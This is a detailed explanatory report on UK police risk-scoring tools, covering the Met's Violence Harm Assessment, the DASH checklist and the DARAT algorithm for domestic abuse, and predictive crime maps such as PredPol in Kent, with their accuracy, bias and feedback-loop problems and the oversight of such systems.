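The Met closed the Matrix on 13 February 2024. It planned to keep the data for one more year, solely to answer people who asked what it held about them, and then destroy it. Any copies that councils or landlords had kept could remain, and people who asked the Met after February 2025 could no longer use its records to prove that a copy was wrong.

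### The Violence Harm Assessment

The Met now uses the Violence Harm Assessment, an existing tool that it adapted. The force says this is not a replacement for its gang tools, though it announced in February 2024 that it would use the assessment instead of the Matrix. The assessment covers violence that mostly happens in public, including knife and gun crime, homicide and aggravated burglary, and people do not need to be in a gang to be listed.

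The Metropolitan Police say the scores come mainly from crime reports, weighted using the Office for National Statistics severity score and the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which West Midlands Police also use. Officers can add intelligence, which is scored according to its reliability. A crime report's score falls by a third every 12 months. If that means a third of what remains, a report worth 900 points would be worth 600 after one year, 400 after two and 267 after three. If it means a third of the original score, the report would be worth nothing after three years. Either way, old allegations count for less over time, but a crime report can still contain an unproven accusation.

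The force does not add people because of their friends or family, so Kieran should not be on this list unless he meets the criteria himself. The table compares the last October count of the Matrix given in MOPAC's review with two counts of the new list. The 2024 figures come from the Metropolitan Police's reply to an information request, and those for 2026 come from its *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026).

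| | Matrix, October 2021 | New list, March 2024 | New list, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People on the list | 2,012 | 1,413 | 1,632 |
| Under 18 | 8% | 29% | 28% |
| Black | 80% | 67% | 62% |
| Female | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |

Black people make up a smaller share of the new list than they did of the Matrix, but the new list has 452 children, almost three times the 154 on the Matrix in 2021. The 62% figure for Black people is based on ethnicity as officers perceived it. Only 45% of people on the list described themselves as Black, but another 15% gave no ethnicity. Among those who gave one, 61% described themselves as Black or of mixed white and Black heritage. On the day the Matrix closed, Liberty, UNJUST UK and Suleiman warned that its replacement would repeat its racial discrimination.

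People also join and leave the list much faster than they did the Matrix, where they often stayed for years. Between 3 March and 3 July 2026, 770 people joined the list and 710 left it, or about 45% of those on it in March. But the chief inspector in Marciniak's study needed three to six months to work with one person, so many people may now leave the list before officers have done much. Local units can also ask the force to remove a name. By spring 2024 they had done so five times, and the force had agreed each time.

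The Met does not use the new list as evidence in court or share it outside the force, which should prevent another leak like Newham's. It says it will not usually tell people whether they are on the list, because the list focuses on the most violent people, and compares this to not telling people when they are under investigation. Under the settlement, people who asked about the Matrix had a right to an answer. Someone on the new list because of a mistaken crime report will usually be refused an answer. They can then complain to the ICO, which can require the Met to give its reasons.

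The force publishes the age, sex and ethnicity of the people on the list, but the figures do not show how many of them later commit violence. In November 2025, a Home Office minister was asked in Parliament about the people on the list and replied that the department was not responsible for it. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) is supposed to review the list every year.

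## Domestic abuse: a checklist and the algorithm built to improve on it

When police attend a domestic abuse call, they grade the danger to the victim. A high grade brings her help, whereas the Met's gangs list mainly exposed people to suspicion. Since 2009, most UK forces have graded the danger with a checklist called DASH (domestic abuse, stalking and honour-based violence). Two forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, have been building an algorithm to grade the danger better.

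### Twenty-seven questions

The attending officer asks the victim 27 questions, including whether she is very frightened, whether the abuse is getting worse, whether she is pregnant or has recently had a baby, whether her partner has ever tried to strangle her, and whether he has a criminal record. The officer records yes, no or not known for each, then grades the case. Standard means there is no evidence that serious harm is likely, medium means serious harm is unlikely unless circumstances change, and high means it could happen at any time.

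No fixed formula turns the answers into a grade. Guidance suggests that 14 or more yes answers should mean high risk, but officers can grade a case high on fewer. Suppose a victim answers yes to nine questions, including those about strangulation and threats to kill. The count alone would not make her high risk, because each yes adds one point, whether the question is about strangulation or money worries. Her grade therefore depends on the officer and, in some forces, on a specialist who checks it.

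Cases graded high risk go to a multi-agency risk assessment conference (MARAC), where professionals share information and agree a plan. Cheshire West and Chester Council's *Assessing risk* explains that an independent domestic violence adviser also contacts everyone at high risk and becomes their main point of contact. According to Kent and colleagues, victims graded standard or medium typically get little or no specialist follow-up. They note that DASH was meant to structure a conversation, but that it works as a prediction once the grade determines who gets help.

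Forces have used the grades very differently. In 2014 the police inspectorate found that 10 of the 28 forces with data graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80% as high risk. The risk to victims is very unlikely to vary that much between areas.

Bethany Fields went to a police station in northern England to report her ex-boyfriend's abuse a month before he stabbed her to death. He had threatened to kill her, but police did not grade her as high risk. Reuters' *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) reports that the police watchdog found the officer was inexperienced and unsupervised. The watchdog also criticised the risk form, saying that a third answer besides yes and no makes officers less likely to establish whether the answer is yes.

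### How well the grades predicted harm

Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, started with about 350,000 incidents from an unnamed large city force. They kept the first incident from 2013 to 2015 for each pair of people. Of these, 41,570 involved partners or former partners. The outcome they measured was a charge within a year for a violent or sexual crime, at least as serious as assault with injury, against the same victim.

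Victims suffered serious harm in 5.6% of the partner cases. Of the cases with serious harm, officers had graded only 5.7% high, 27% medium and 67% standard. Their grades had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.544, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In every 10,000 cases, officers gave a high grade to 32 victims who suffered serious harm and about 330 who had no such harm on record. A high grade was therefore right about 9% of the time, against 5.6% for a case picked at random.

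A later study by researchers at Manchester and Seville universities found that 96.3% of high-risk cases had received a lower grade, Reuters reports.

Ellen Miller, head of SafeLives, the charity that co-developed DASH, told Reuters that the problem was "police officers' values and behaviours", not the form. Turner and colleagues in effect tested this by giving the same 27 answers to statistical models. The best simple model reached an AUC of 0.596, better than the officers but still poor. For 30,000 victims a year, it would have correctly put about 40 more people in the high-risk group. The recorded answers therefore did not contain a strong signal that officers could have used.

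Better interviews might have produced better answers, though, which partly supports Miller. In 52% of cases where officers recorded that the abuser had no criminal record, the force's own files showed that he had one. Where they recorded "not known", he had a record in 76% of cases. The question about his record was among the most useful predictors, and officers could have answered it from their own computers. Some officers also obtained answers that predicted harm better than their colleagues' did.

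Officers' risk grades followed the victim's fear and whether she said the abuse was getting worse, but these two factors predicted little. Pregnancy or a recent birth was one of the strongest predictors in the partner model. Fawziyah Javed was 17 weeks pregnant when her husband pushed her to her death in 2021. Her mother told Reuters that police had graded Javed's risk as medium and never referred her for high-risk support.

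### Criminal records against the checklist

*Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Ivandic and Kirchmaier, 2020) used 165,064 calls to Greater Manchester Police about partners and former partners, from April 2014 to July 2018. The outcome was any report to police, within a year, of violence with injury or a sexual offence involving the same two people. This followed 11.8% of calls. The rate was 6.7% after a pair's first call and 28.8% from the eighth call onwards.

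The researchers trained random forests, the method Durham used, on 90% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. One forest used the DASH answers and the officer's grade, another used two years of both people's criminal and domestic abuse records, and a third used everything. They tuned each forest to produce about ten wrong flags for every missed case because they considered a miss worse. The table shows the results for the 16,203 test calls. The last column is this report's own calculation, which counts one point for each wrong flag and ten for each miss.

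| Method | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | Precision | Cost in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 1,917 | – | 19,170 |
| Officers' high grades | 1,380 | 215 | 1,702 | 15.6% | 18,185 |
| Forest, DASH data | 7,947 | 1,284 | 633 | 16.2% | 12,993 |
| Forest, criminal records | 7,299 | 1,334 | 583 | 18.3% | 11,795 |
| Forest, both | 7,107 | 1,342 | 575 | 18.9% | 11,515 |
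| Flag everybody | 16,203 | 1,917 | 0 | 11.8% | 14,286 |

Much of the forests' advantage comes from flagging over five times as many people as the officers did. But if the officers had added cases at random until their list was as long as the criminal records forest's, they would have found about 895 of the victims. The forest found 1,334, so it also ranked cases better. The forest that used both DASH and criminal records found only eight more victims.

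Grogger and colleagues suggested running the criminal records model while the caller is still on the phone, to help decide which calls need the fastest response. A closer assessment would then separate the dangerous cases from the many false positives. They tried using the DASH answers for that second step, but the model flagged very few cases, however heavily they weighted missed ones.

### What DARAT predicts

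The Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT) uses both criminal records and DASH answers. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police described it in a February 2024 entry on the government's register of algorithms. Each force was to have its own version. Tori Olphin, a data scientist and former police officer, led the technical work.

The forces' main complaint about DASH was that its grades have no time limit or measurable outcome, so nobody can say how often they are right. DARAT's grades are predictions about the next year:

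- Standard: no domestic offending.
- Medium: domestic offending, but none of the offences on a list of the most serious.
- High: at least one offence on that list, which covers those causing or risking serious physical or mental harm, or death.

One model predicts whether the victim or the suspect will appear again, in either role. Another predicts only whether the suspect will offend again, and does not use the victim's details.

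The predictors cover the incident, such as its type and any weapon, and the suspect's and victim's records from the previous two years. The suspect's record includes violence, sexual offences, drugs, weapons and breaches of court orders. The victim's includes earlier victimisation and any history as a suspect. The models also use police warning flags, missing person reports and past DASH answers. The team trained DARAT on incidents from March 2017 to March 2020 and followed them to March 2021, so the follow-up for many later incidents fell during Covid lockdowns, which the forces list as a risk.

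The forces reported that DASH graded 46.83% of cases correctly. The first DARAT model graded roughly 67% correctly and was nearly three times as sensitive to high-harm outcomes as DASH.

But the forces assessed DASH against DARAT's definitions. Suppose an officer grades a case standard, and eight months later the man breaks his former partner's window. The grade was correct under DASH, because no serious harm followed, but it counts as an error because DARAT's definitions make the case medium. A medium grade also counts as an error if nothing happens afterwards, even though medium under DASH means that harm is unlikely unless something changes. This comparison favours a model trained to predict DARAT's categories over officers who were never told about them.

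The sensitivity figure is more informative, because missing a serious offence is a failure under either system. But it is hard to interpret without the number of cases flagged, since any tool can catch more by flagging more. If DASH caught 11% of serious cases, as in Greater Manchester, a tool that caught three times as many would still miss two-thirds. The accuracy figure also means little without the base rate. The forces published neither the number of flags nor the base rate, and said that much refinement and bias checking remained.

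### When protection works, the warning looks wrong

If police visits had kept Mark, the invented burglar, from offending, his score would have looked like a false positive. The same would happen if DARAT graded Leanne's case high, police arrested her partner, Craig, and no further offence occurred that year. Under DARAT's definitions, the correct grade would then be standard.

Suppose there are 100 cases like Leanne's, of which 60 would end in a serious offence if nobody stepped in. Police and advisers act on all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60. The records show 20 serious offences, so the tool's precision appears to be 20%. If the developers retrain DARAT on these records, it will assign a 20% risk to cases with strangulation and death threats. If the threshold for a high grade is 30%, the new version will no longer grade such cases high. The help then stops, and 60 of the next 100 cases end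 in a serious offence. Retraining again would restore the high grade, but only after those victims had been hurt.

Prison has the same effect. If a court jails Craig for a year, he cannot attack Leanne at home, and his record will look like that of a man who posed no threat. The forces planned to obtain prison data and remove cases in which the suspect could not have offended. Removing these cases is better than counting the suspects as safe, but like the custody rule in the Ministry of Justice study, it could exclude the worst cases. If Craig is in prison because he attacked Leanne again two months after the first call, his case should stay in DARAT's training data.

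The forces thought police protection had probably made little difference to the data used to build DARAT. They wrote that a major reduction in serious cases was "sadly" unlikely, because so many had occurred and so little was known about what works. Turner and colleagues found some support for this. When they added information about charges and other police outcomes to the officers' grades, the AUC for partner cases rose only from 0.544 to 0.545.

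Successful protection also cannot explain most of DASH's failures, though it can make a tool's flags look much less accurate than they are. In every 10,000 of the partner cases that Turner and colleagues studied, 32 victims with a high grade and 528 with a lower grade suffered serious harm. If help had prevented two-thirds of the harm in the high group, 96 of those victims would have suffered it without help, and the precision of the high grade would have been about 27% instead of 9%. But officers would still have missed 528 of the 624 victims of serious harm, or 85%.

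Grogger and colleagues checked for the same problem by removing every case graded high from the training data, and the results barely changed. This suggests these protected cases had little influence on their model, which is unsurprising because they made up only 9% of the total. The test doesn't show how many attacks the protection prevented.

A good algorithm would make the problem worse. Officers' DASH grades were close to random, so help was spread thinly over all kinds of cases and did not distort any particular pattern in the records. If DARAT worked, help would go mainly to the cases it scored as high risk, and the records of those cases would become the least reliable for retraining.

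The usual remedy is a hold-out group, a set of cases in which officers act without seeing the score, so that developers can compare outcomes with and without it. The forces called this "more ethically complicated" in domestic abuse, because some victims in the group might miss help they would have received if officers had seen the score. They said they had to find a solution before using any model live. Durham's approach, in which officers made their own forecasts without seeing the model's, would give DARAT a fair first test, but it would not solve the problem of retraining after launch. Where there are too few advisers for everyone near the threshold, police could choose among similar cases at random. No victim would lose a guaranteed place, and researchers could measure what the help achieved.

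### Abuse that nobody reports

The records also leave out abuse that nobody tells the police about. A woman who calls once and never again counts as safe, even if the abuse continued and she decided that calling was pointless. If she stopped calling because officers treated her badly, their response still looks successful in the data.

As with undetected reoffending, uneven recording can make one group look safer than another. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 victims, and 100 in each group suffer serious violence in a year. In the first group 60 of them report it, but in the second, where people trust the police less, only 30 do. A model that learned from these records and flagged risks above 5% would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

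Ngozi Fulani, who runs Sistah Space, a charity for victims of African and Caribbean heritage, told Reuters that DASH may not work for many of them because they mistrust the police. An algorithm trained on police records could have the same problem, giving lower grades to victims whose abuse the police seldom record, so that they miss out on help. When police score suspects instead, a group benefits from having its offences under-recorded, because its lower scores attract less police attention.

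Turner and colleagues note that victims are more likely to report severe violence, so the reporting gap should matter less for serious offences. It matters more for DARAT's line between standard and medium risk, which depends on whether anyone reports even a minor offence. Coercive control, in which an abuser dominates a partner's daily life through threats, isolation or control of money, is even harder to capture. Turner and colleagues think its victims are less likely to involve the police, and that harm measures based on recorded crime give more weight to physical violence.

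Some reported abuse also goes missing. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police noted that they might not see later offences by people who live outside their areas, and that one person can have several identity numbers in their systems. If Craig's second assault were recorded under a different number, his first would look like an isolated incident.

### What a wrong flag costs

Leanne would suffer little harm if an adviser rang her unnecessarily, but she may be killed if nobody does. That justifies a much lower threshold than in Durham's custody suites, where a wrong high grade could deny a suspect the chance to avoid prosecution. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong flag, it makes sense to flag any case with a risk above about 9%. The average risk across calls in Greater Manchester was higher than that. In the table above, flagging everybody results in fewer penalty points than relying on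 the officers' grades.

No support service could take every case, and a random forest that flags 45% of calls, with a precision of 18%, can't be used to decide who gets an adviser. How the model ranks calls matters more here than the threshold for flagging them, as it did for the children on Bristol's exploitation lists. Grogger and colleagues' random forest based on criminal records produced a short list at its default setting. It flagged 205 of the 16,203 calls, 98 of them correctly (48% precision), but missed 95% of the violence.

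The forces planned to use DARAT's flags both to bring help and to pick out suspects who pose a repeated risk, for discussion at meetings between agencies. They described this second use as care and problem solving, but it could include offender management. A wrong flag would put a man under suspicion even though he may never have been charged, and the predictors include police warnings and earlier incidents in which he was only a suspect. One threshold cannot suit both uses, because the low one that protects Leanne would put many men on the suspects' list by mistake.

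The forces also expected to ask officers for stronger evidence to lower DARAT's grade than to raise it. This is sensible when an officer is deciding whether to ring a victim, but on a list of suspects it would make a mistaken high grade harder to remove.

### What police use now

In February 2024 neither force was using DARAT to make decisions, and both intended to keep DASH alongside it to comply with national policy. By early December 2026 there was no known public evidence that either had started using it. Olphin and Lewis Prescott-Mayling, the Thames Valley detective responsible for the tool, co-wrote Kent and colleagues' 2026 paper on the ethics of risk tools. The group did not use DARAT as a case study because it avoided tools in which its members had an interest.

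The official replacement for DASH is another questionnaire, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), which the College of Policing developed for officers who attend calls. It uses open questions and pays more attention to coercive control, which became a crime only in 2015. The College's *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour* reports that a pilot raised the proportion of officers coming to the same decision by 38%. Agreement is useful because forces have differed so widely, but officers can agree on a wrong grade. Nobody appears to have published a test of DARA like the one Turner and colleagues ran on DASH.

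Forces have been slow to switch from DASH to DARA. Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers 'snapshot' of risks for domestic abuse* cites a BBC information request showing that more than half still used DASH three years after DARA's introduction. In April 2026, however, the Home Office's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 (accessible)* called DARA the main tool of officers attending calls, though it added that Avon and Somerset Police did not use it. The National Police Chiefs' Council's statement *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025) explains that some forces use DARA at the scene and DASH for a fuller assessment later, so both accounts can be true.

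In the same statement, the College says that predictive AI models may inform decisions, but that existing ones cannot yet replace the interview with the victim. The studies of DASH support using both. Criminal records predicted recorded violence better than victims' answers did, but a victim who has never called the police before has few records, and only she can describe what has happened at home.

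It is less clear who will replace DASH, or when. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the government had asked SafeLives to look at how DASH might be rewritten. Two weeks later, SafeLives' *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025) said that the charity was only running a short listening exercise, and called for a government-led review. It opposed scrapping DASH before there was a safe, tested alternative. Jess Phillips, then the minister responsible, similarly said that police had to make the best of the existing system "until I can replace it", according to The Week's *Dash*.

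The government's measures since then have mostly concerned parts of the response to domestic abuse other than the grading itself, including domestic abuse specialists in emergency control rooms and court orders that can require an abuser to wear an electronic tag. The Home Office's *Government response to the 'learning from loss' report (accessible)* (2026) records 111 domestic homicides in the year to March 2025. The police chiefs count more than 400,000 domestic abuse incidents a year, so even if every killing had followed one of them, at most one incident in 3,600 would have been followed by a killing.

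## Maps that predict where crime will happen

After a burglary, police usually have an address but no suspect, so they can give the street a risk score but not the burglar. Of the 33 forces on Amnesty International's list, 32 have used some way of predicting crime by place.

### How a square on the map gets its score

Place prediction relies on the near-repeat pattern, in which homes near a burglary are at higher risk for a while afterwards, perhaps because the burglar returns to a street that suited him. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015) cites research from the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles, where more than 100 burglaries between 2001 and 2005 took place within three hours and 200 metres of an earlier one.

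Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give a formula that combines this pattern with a street's long-term record. Their software divides a police area into squares 150 metres wide and calculates for each one:

expected crimes per day = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the square's background rate, which comes from a year of crime records, and t is the number of days since each past crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and ω is how fast that effect fades. The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the force's records.

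Suppose θ and ω are both 0.2, so that each crime adds 0.04 to the rate at first, and this amount shrinks by about 18% a day. The High Street has a background rate of 0.03 and no recent crime. Mill Lane's background rate is only 0.005, but it had burglaries yesterday and three days ago, which add 0.033 and 0.022. Mill Lane's total is 0.060, twice that of the High Street, so it gets the patrol. If nothing more happens there, a week later its rate will be below 0.02 and the High Street will have the higher rate again.

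In this formula, a burglary in the next square adds nothing, even if it happened just over the boundary. The Metropolitan Police's own model, which the force tried from 2013, spread each crime's weight over a circle of 250 metres, with most of it close to the scene. A crime had a weight of 3 in the first week, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

Both methods need accurate crime locations. Bryant and colleagues cite a study by West Midlands Police and the University of Salford which found that only 31% of robberies were recorded in the correct place. The average error was 193 metres, more than the width of one square. Times are often vague too. A driver who parks at eight and finds the window broken at six can't tell police when it happened. In a test in Reading and Slough, only 36% of thefts from vehicles fell clearly within one eight-hour shift.

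### PredPol in Kent

Kent Police was the first force in England and Wales to buy software that predicts where crime will happen, from the American company PredPol. The force began a four-month pilot in Medway in December 2012 and extended the system to the whole county in spring 2013. KentOnline reports that the system cost £100,000 a year. According to another article on the site, that is about the cost of two police officers.

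The force started with five years of recorded crimes and three years of antisocial behaviour reports. Officers carried a map marked with red boxes and drove to the nearest one when they had time. Mark Johnson, the force's head of analysis, said that some boxes came and went, while others stayed because, for example, a local shop was selling alcohol to children.

Between January and April 2013, Mohler and colleagues compared their algorithm with a Kent analyst in two parts of the county, Maidstone and Sevenoaks. The algorithm and the analyst each picked 20 squares per area for every 12-hour shift. No officer saw the squares, so patrols could not affect the result. The table shows the hit rate, which is the share of crimes that took place inside the chosen squares (recall applied to places). The last three rows are for simpler methods.

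| How the squares were chosen | Maidstone | Sevenoaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Kent's analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Most crimes in the past 7 days | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| Most crimes in the past 3 days | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| At random | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The algorithm beat the analyst, who had spent three to four hours a day on the task, mostly studying where prolific offenders lived and worked. But two of the seven researchers had founded PredPol, three more held shares in it, and the other two worked for the police forces that took part. They also didn't report how well a simple count of the past year's crimes, which a force can do on a spreadsheet, would have performed. In Los Angeles, where they ran a similar test, 62% of the algorithm's squares were still in the same place 30 days later, so its predictions probably depended largely on each place's background crime rate.

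Recall is also a poor measure of how often officers will encounter a crime. The algorithm chose up to 2,320 squares in Maidstone during the 58-day test, and 60 crimes took place in them. That is about one crime for every 39 squares, with each square counted for a full 12 hours. Bryant and colleagues calculated that from August 2014 to January 2015 officers spent an average of only 30 minutes per shift in a square, with a standard deviation of 42 minutes, so some squares got hours and many got very little. At Maidstone's rate, a half-hour visit would coincide with a crime roughly once in 900 visits.

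A visit can still be worthwhile if it puts a burglar off, and some visits lead to an arrest. In Medway, officers who followed the map to a place they would not normally have gone found a mother and child just after a man had sexually assaulted them, and arrested a suspect nearby. Johnson called such cases rare, and a few were to be expected among more than 21,000 recorded visits in six months.

### Why Kent could not show less crime

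Kent Police reported that street violence fell by 6% during the Medway pilot. According to the BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*, crime then rose in the first year of countywide use, and the force said officers had not known how to use the system. KentOnline later reported a 7% fall in low-level street crime since the launch. None of these figures comes with a comparison group, and once the whole county had the software, no part of Kent could serve as one.

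Recorded crime in Kent rose by 28% in the year to September 2017, but nobody could tell from that figure whether the patrols had prevented anything, partly because police had changed how they recorded crime. The deputy chief constable told KentOnline that a fight between four people outside a nightclub used to count as one affray, but could now count as four assaults and one affray.

Kent Police let its PredPol contract lapse in March 2018. Superintendent John Phillips said the software had a good record of predicting where crimes were likely, but that it was "more challenging" to show that the force had used the information to reduce crime. PredPol's chief executive described Kent as a "customer on pause".

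In a 2015 survey of about 100 Metropolitan Police officers and staff, 56% thought the maps were inaccurate or no better than earlier methods, and only 23% used them every shift. An analysis of three London boroughs found a slight fall in crime that could have been due to chance.

Bryant and colleagues also tested four forecasting products, including the Met's, in Reading and Slough. In Reading the products predicted between 13% and 54% of thefts from the person but at most 5% of burglaries, although the near-repeat pattern is supposed to be strongest for burglary. Many of the successful theft forecasts were in Reading's main shopping area, where local officers would already expect pickpockets.

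### How patrols create the records

Privacy International (2019) objects that predictive programs such as Kent's learn from biased police data and send officers back to places they already over-police. How true this is depends on how each type of offence gets recorded.

People who buy cannabis don't report it to the police, so police mostly learn of drug offences by looking for them. In a hypothetical example, two estates, Ashdown and Birchwood, each have 1,000 drug offences a year. The force has 1,000 patrol hours to divide between them, and officers record one offence for every ten hours. Ashdown has a bad reputation, so it gets 600 of the hours, and officers record 60 offences there and 40 in Birchwood. The software therefore ranks Ashdown first, and each year the force moves another 100 hours there.

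| Year | Hours in Ashdown | Hours in Birchwood | Offences recorded in Ashdown | Offences recorded in Birchwood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

By the fourth year the force has recorded nine times as much drug crime in Ashdown as in the other estate, although the two are identical. The map also seems to be improving, because the share of recorded offences in its top-ranked area has risen from 60% to 90%. If the force had divided its hours in proportion to the records, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40, because the data would never have revealed the error.

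Victims report burglaries, so the records don't depend on police finding them. If two estates, Ashdown and Birchwood, each have 100 burglaries and residents report 80 of them, the records show 80 for each estate, wherever the patrols go. If patrols then deter ten burglaries in Ashdown, its recorded count falls to 72 and the map ranks Birchwood as higher risk, so patrols can move to where more burglaries are happening. The records can still mislead if residents of one estate trust the police less and report only 60 of every 100 burglaries, but patrols did not create that gap and moving them won't necessarily close it.

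In early 2018 Kent Police was feeding records of burglary, criminal damage, theft and antisocial behaviour into PredPol. The public reports most of these, so the drug example does not apply well to Kent's map. Antisocial behaviour is the most likely exception, since some incidents are recorded only because an officer saw them.

But patrols also find offences that the map doesn't predict. *Predictive technology gives Kent Police visible presence in community policing* (Jacques, 2013) describes a day of action with PredPol that led to almost 20 arrests, for offences that included drug possession and carrying a knife. Such offences may never enter the map, but they go on people's records. In a force that also scores people, as Avon and Somerset does, a drug offence then raises that person's score. A map based entirely on burglaries can therefore create a feedback loop in the scores of people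 who live near the boxes.

Police can also use a map of places to focus on particular people. The Independent's *The real Minority Report?* describes how, during the Medway trial, a sergeant knocked on the door of Danny, a young man with a history of theft, and woke him. Danny complained that the police were always hassling him.

### Amnesty's charge of racism

Amnesty International published *Automated Racism* in February 2025. Amnesty International UK summarised it by saying that almost three-quarters of UK forces try to predict crime "by racially profiling communities". That figure covers any force that has ever used such a system, so Kent, which used PredPol for five years and then stopped, would still count. The figure also does not measure how much patrol time the maps direct.

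Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing* (2025) reports Amnesty's argument that the systems learn from historically biased data and so direct even more policing at poor and racialised communities. The argument is strongest for maps that use data on drug offences, weapons possession or stop and search, and weaker for maps of reported burglaries, which may send patrols to a poor neighbourhood because its residents suffer more burglary and want something done about it.

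Even accurate maps can lead to harm. If only one square in 39 has a crime during a shift, nearly everyone an officer meets there is innocent. A few more minutes of visible patrol will affect them little, but a few more searches might hurt them, and the people searched will be those who live in the squares. Mohler and colleagues let officers choose their tactics, and their trial did not measure whom officers stopped.

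Ministers and police chiefs continued to support place prediction after the study. Six months later the government announced a national crime map, and Gavin Stephens, who chairs the National Police Chiefs' Council, has since welcomed the research programme funding it. The announcement included a warning from Tracey Burley, head of the charity St Giles, that "certain communities risk being unfairly profiled".

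### Patrols work, but does the algorithm add anything?

There is good evidence that patrolling small, high-crime places reduces crime. In a randomised trial in Philadelphia, police ranked 120 hot spots using only a count of three years of crimes, weighted towards recent years. They sent new recruits to walk 60 of them for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and those places had 23% less crime than the other 60.

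Shorter visits may also work. Police in Sacramento spent about 15 minutes in each of their selected hot spots every two hours. Over 90 days, serious crime there was 25% lower than a year earlier, while it rose by 27% in the untreated hot spots. That schedule would add up to about 90 minutes in a 12-hour shift, three times the Kent average. Groff, Ratcliffe and colleagues write in *Does What Police Do at Hot Spots Matter?* that researchers did not know which tactics worked best once officers arrived.

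The argument that an algorithm chooses places to patrol better than an analyst relies heavily on the Los Angeles part of the study by Mohler and colleagues. On each of 510 days, a random draw decided whether officers in one of three police divisions received map squares chosen by the algorithm or by an analyst, and the officers didn't know which they had. The researchers reported that patrols using the algorithm's squares cut crime by 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' squares had less than half that effect, which could have been due to chance.

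The researchers got the 7.4% figure by comparing days when officers spent a lot of time in the algorithm's squares with days when they spent little. CrimeSolutions, an American government website that rates crime programmes, wrongly describes it as the difference between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers went to the squares when they had time to spare, and they presumably had less of it on days with more crime. That would make crime look lower on days with more patrols even if the patrols did nothing.

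Because days were assigned to the algorithm or the analysts at random, the published crime counts allow a fairer comparison. In the Foothill division there were 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. In Southwest the averages were 8.4 and 8.0, but the analyst figure is too low because it leaves out some shifts. The algorithm's supposed advantage was only about a third of a crime per day in each division, which is too small to detect reliably in 510 days. The trial therefore shows that the algorithm predicted crime better than the analysts did, but not that it prevented more crime.

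### The national crime map

In August 2025 the UK government promised a real-time, interactive map of England and Wales that would predict where knife crime was likely and spot early signs of antisocial behaviour (*AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, 2025). The first £4 million was for research teams to build prototypes by April 2026, and the map is due to be working by 2030. It is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". Kent's software used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Because the national map would also use data about people, it could come much closer to scoring individuals.

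UKRI's *£50m research and innovation programme launched to make Britain's streets safer* describes a second phase, in which the public research funder will develop the map and run local pilots that aim to cut the targeted crime by 30%, starting with knife crime. *Mapping technology to target knife crime in County Durham* (Fox, April 2026) reported that the Home Office was about to share new national mapping technology with forces. The UK government (2026) put £26 million into patrols and other work in knife crime hot spots in 27 force areas, which together have 90% of the knife crime in England and Wales. It is unclear whether the Home Office's mapping technology came from the £4 million prototypes, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of the prototypes' accuracy.

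The choice of records will matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Stabbings usually come to light because someone is hurt, but police find most people who carry knives by searching them. A map that counts possession offences alongside stabbings could therefore create the same feedback loop as in the drug example. The 30% target will be hard to assess without comparison areas. It is also higher than the 23% that Philadelphia achieved with officers on foot for 16 hours a day.

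Developers could add predictors other than past crime. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (July 2026) lists 49 candidates. The reviewers collected 1,114 analyses from 62 British papers and found, for example, that burglary, robbery and theft were higher where there was more deprivation, and violent crime was higher where there was more unemployment. They rated the evidence for 18 predictors as good, but this means only that at least seven analyses covered each one. They also stress that the links do not prove cause.

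Adding deprivation data might improve a map's hit rate. It would also raise the score of every poor street, including those where nobody had reported a crime all year, and the residents could do nothing to lower their street's score.

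## Who can find out about a score, challenge it or stop it

Residents can do almost nothing about their street's score on a crime map. A person the police score by name has more rights, at least on paper, because data protection law covers the score as personal data. Avon and Somerset Police is the best force for testing these rights and the other safeguards, because campaigners and journalists have been sending it requests for years.

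### Impact assessments

Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a police force must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The ICO's guidance lists profiling that leads to significant decisions and large-scale use of criminal offence data as high risk, so scoring every recent offender in a region qualifies. The assessment must describe the system, the risks to the people in it and what the force will do to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the force must consult the ICO before it goes ahead, and the ICO has six weeks to respond, or about ten in a complex case. In all other cases the force judges its own system and has no duty to publish the assessment.

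Avon and Somerset Police has followed this rule unevenly. In *DPIAs Qlik App*, its reply to a January 2024 request, the force released signed assessments for three apps, including the Offender Management App. For an app about sex workers that was in use, it could find only an unsigned draft with sections marked for further review.

Avon and Somerset Police had no completed assessment of its Early Intervention App, which shows officers scores for future violence, when a member of the public asked for it in April 2025. The force should have completed one before officers could see the scores. It did have an assessment of the offender risk model behind the app, but staff were still amending it. The force called the missing app assessment an "oversight", began arranging one and cut access to a "minimal number of users". It seems to have acted only because of the request.

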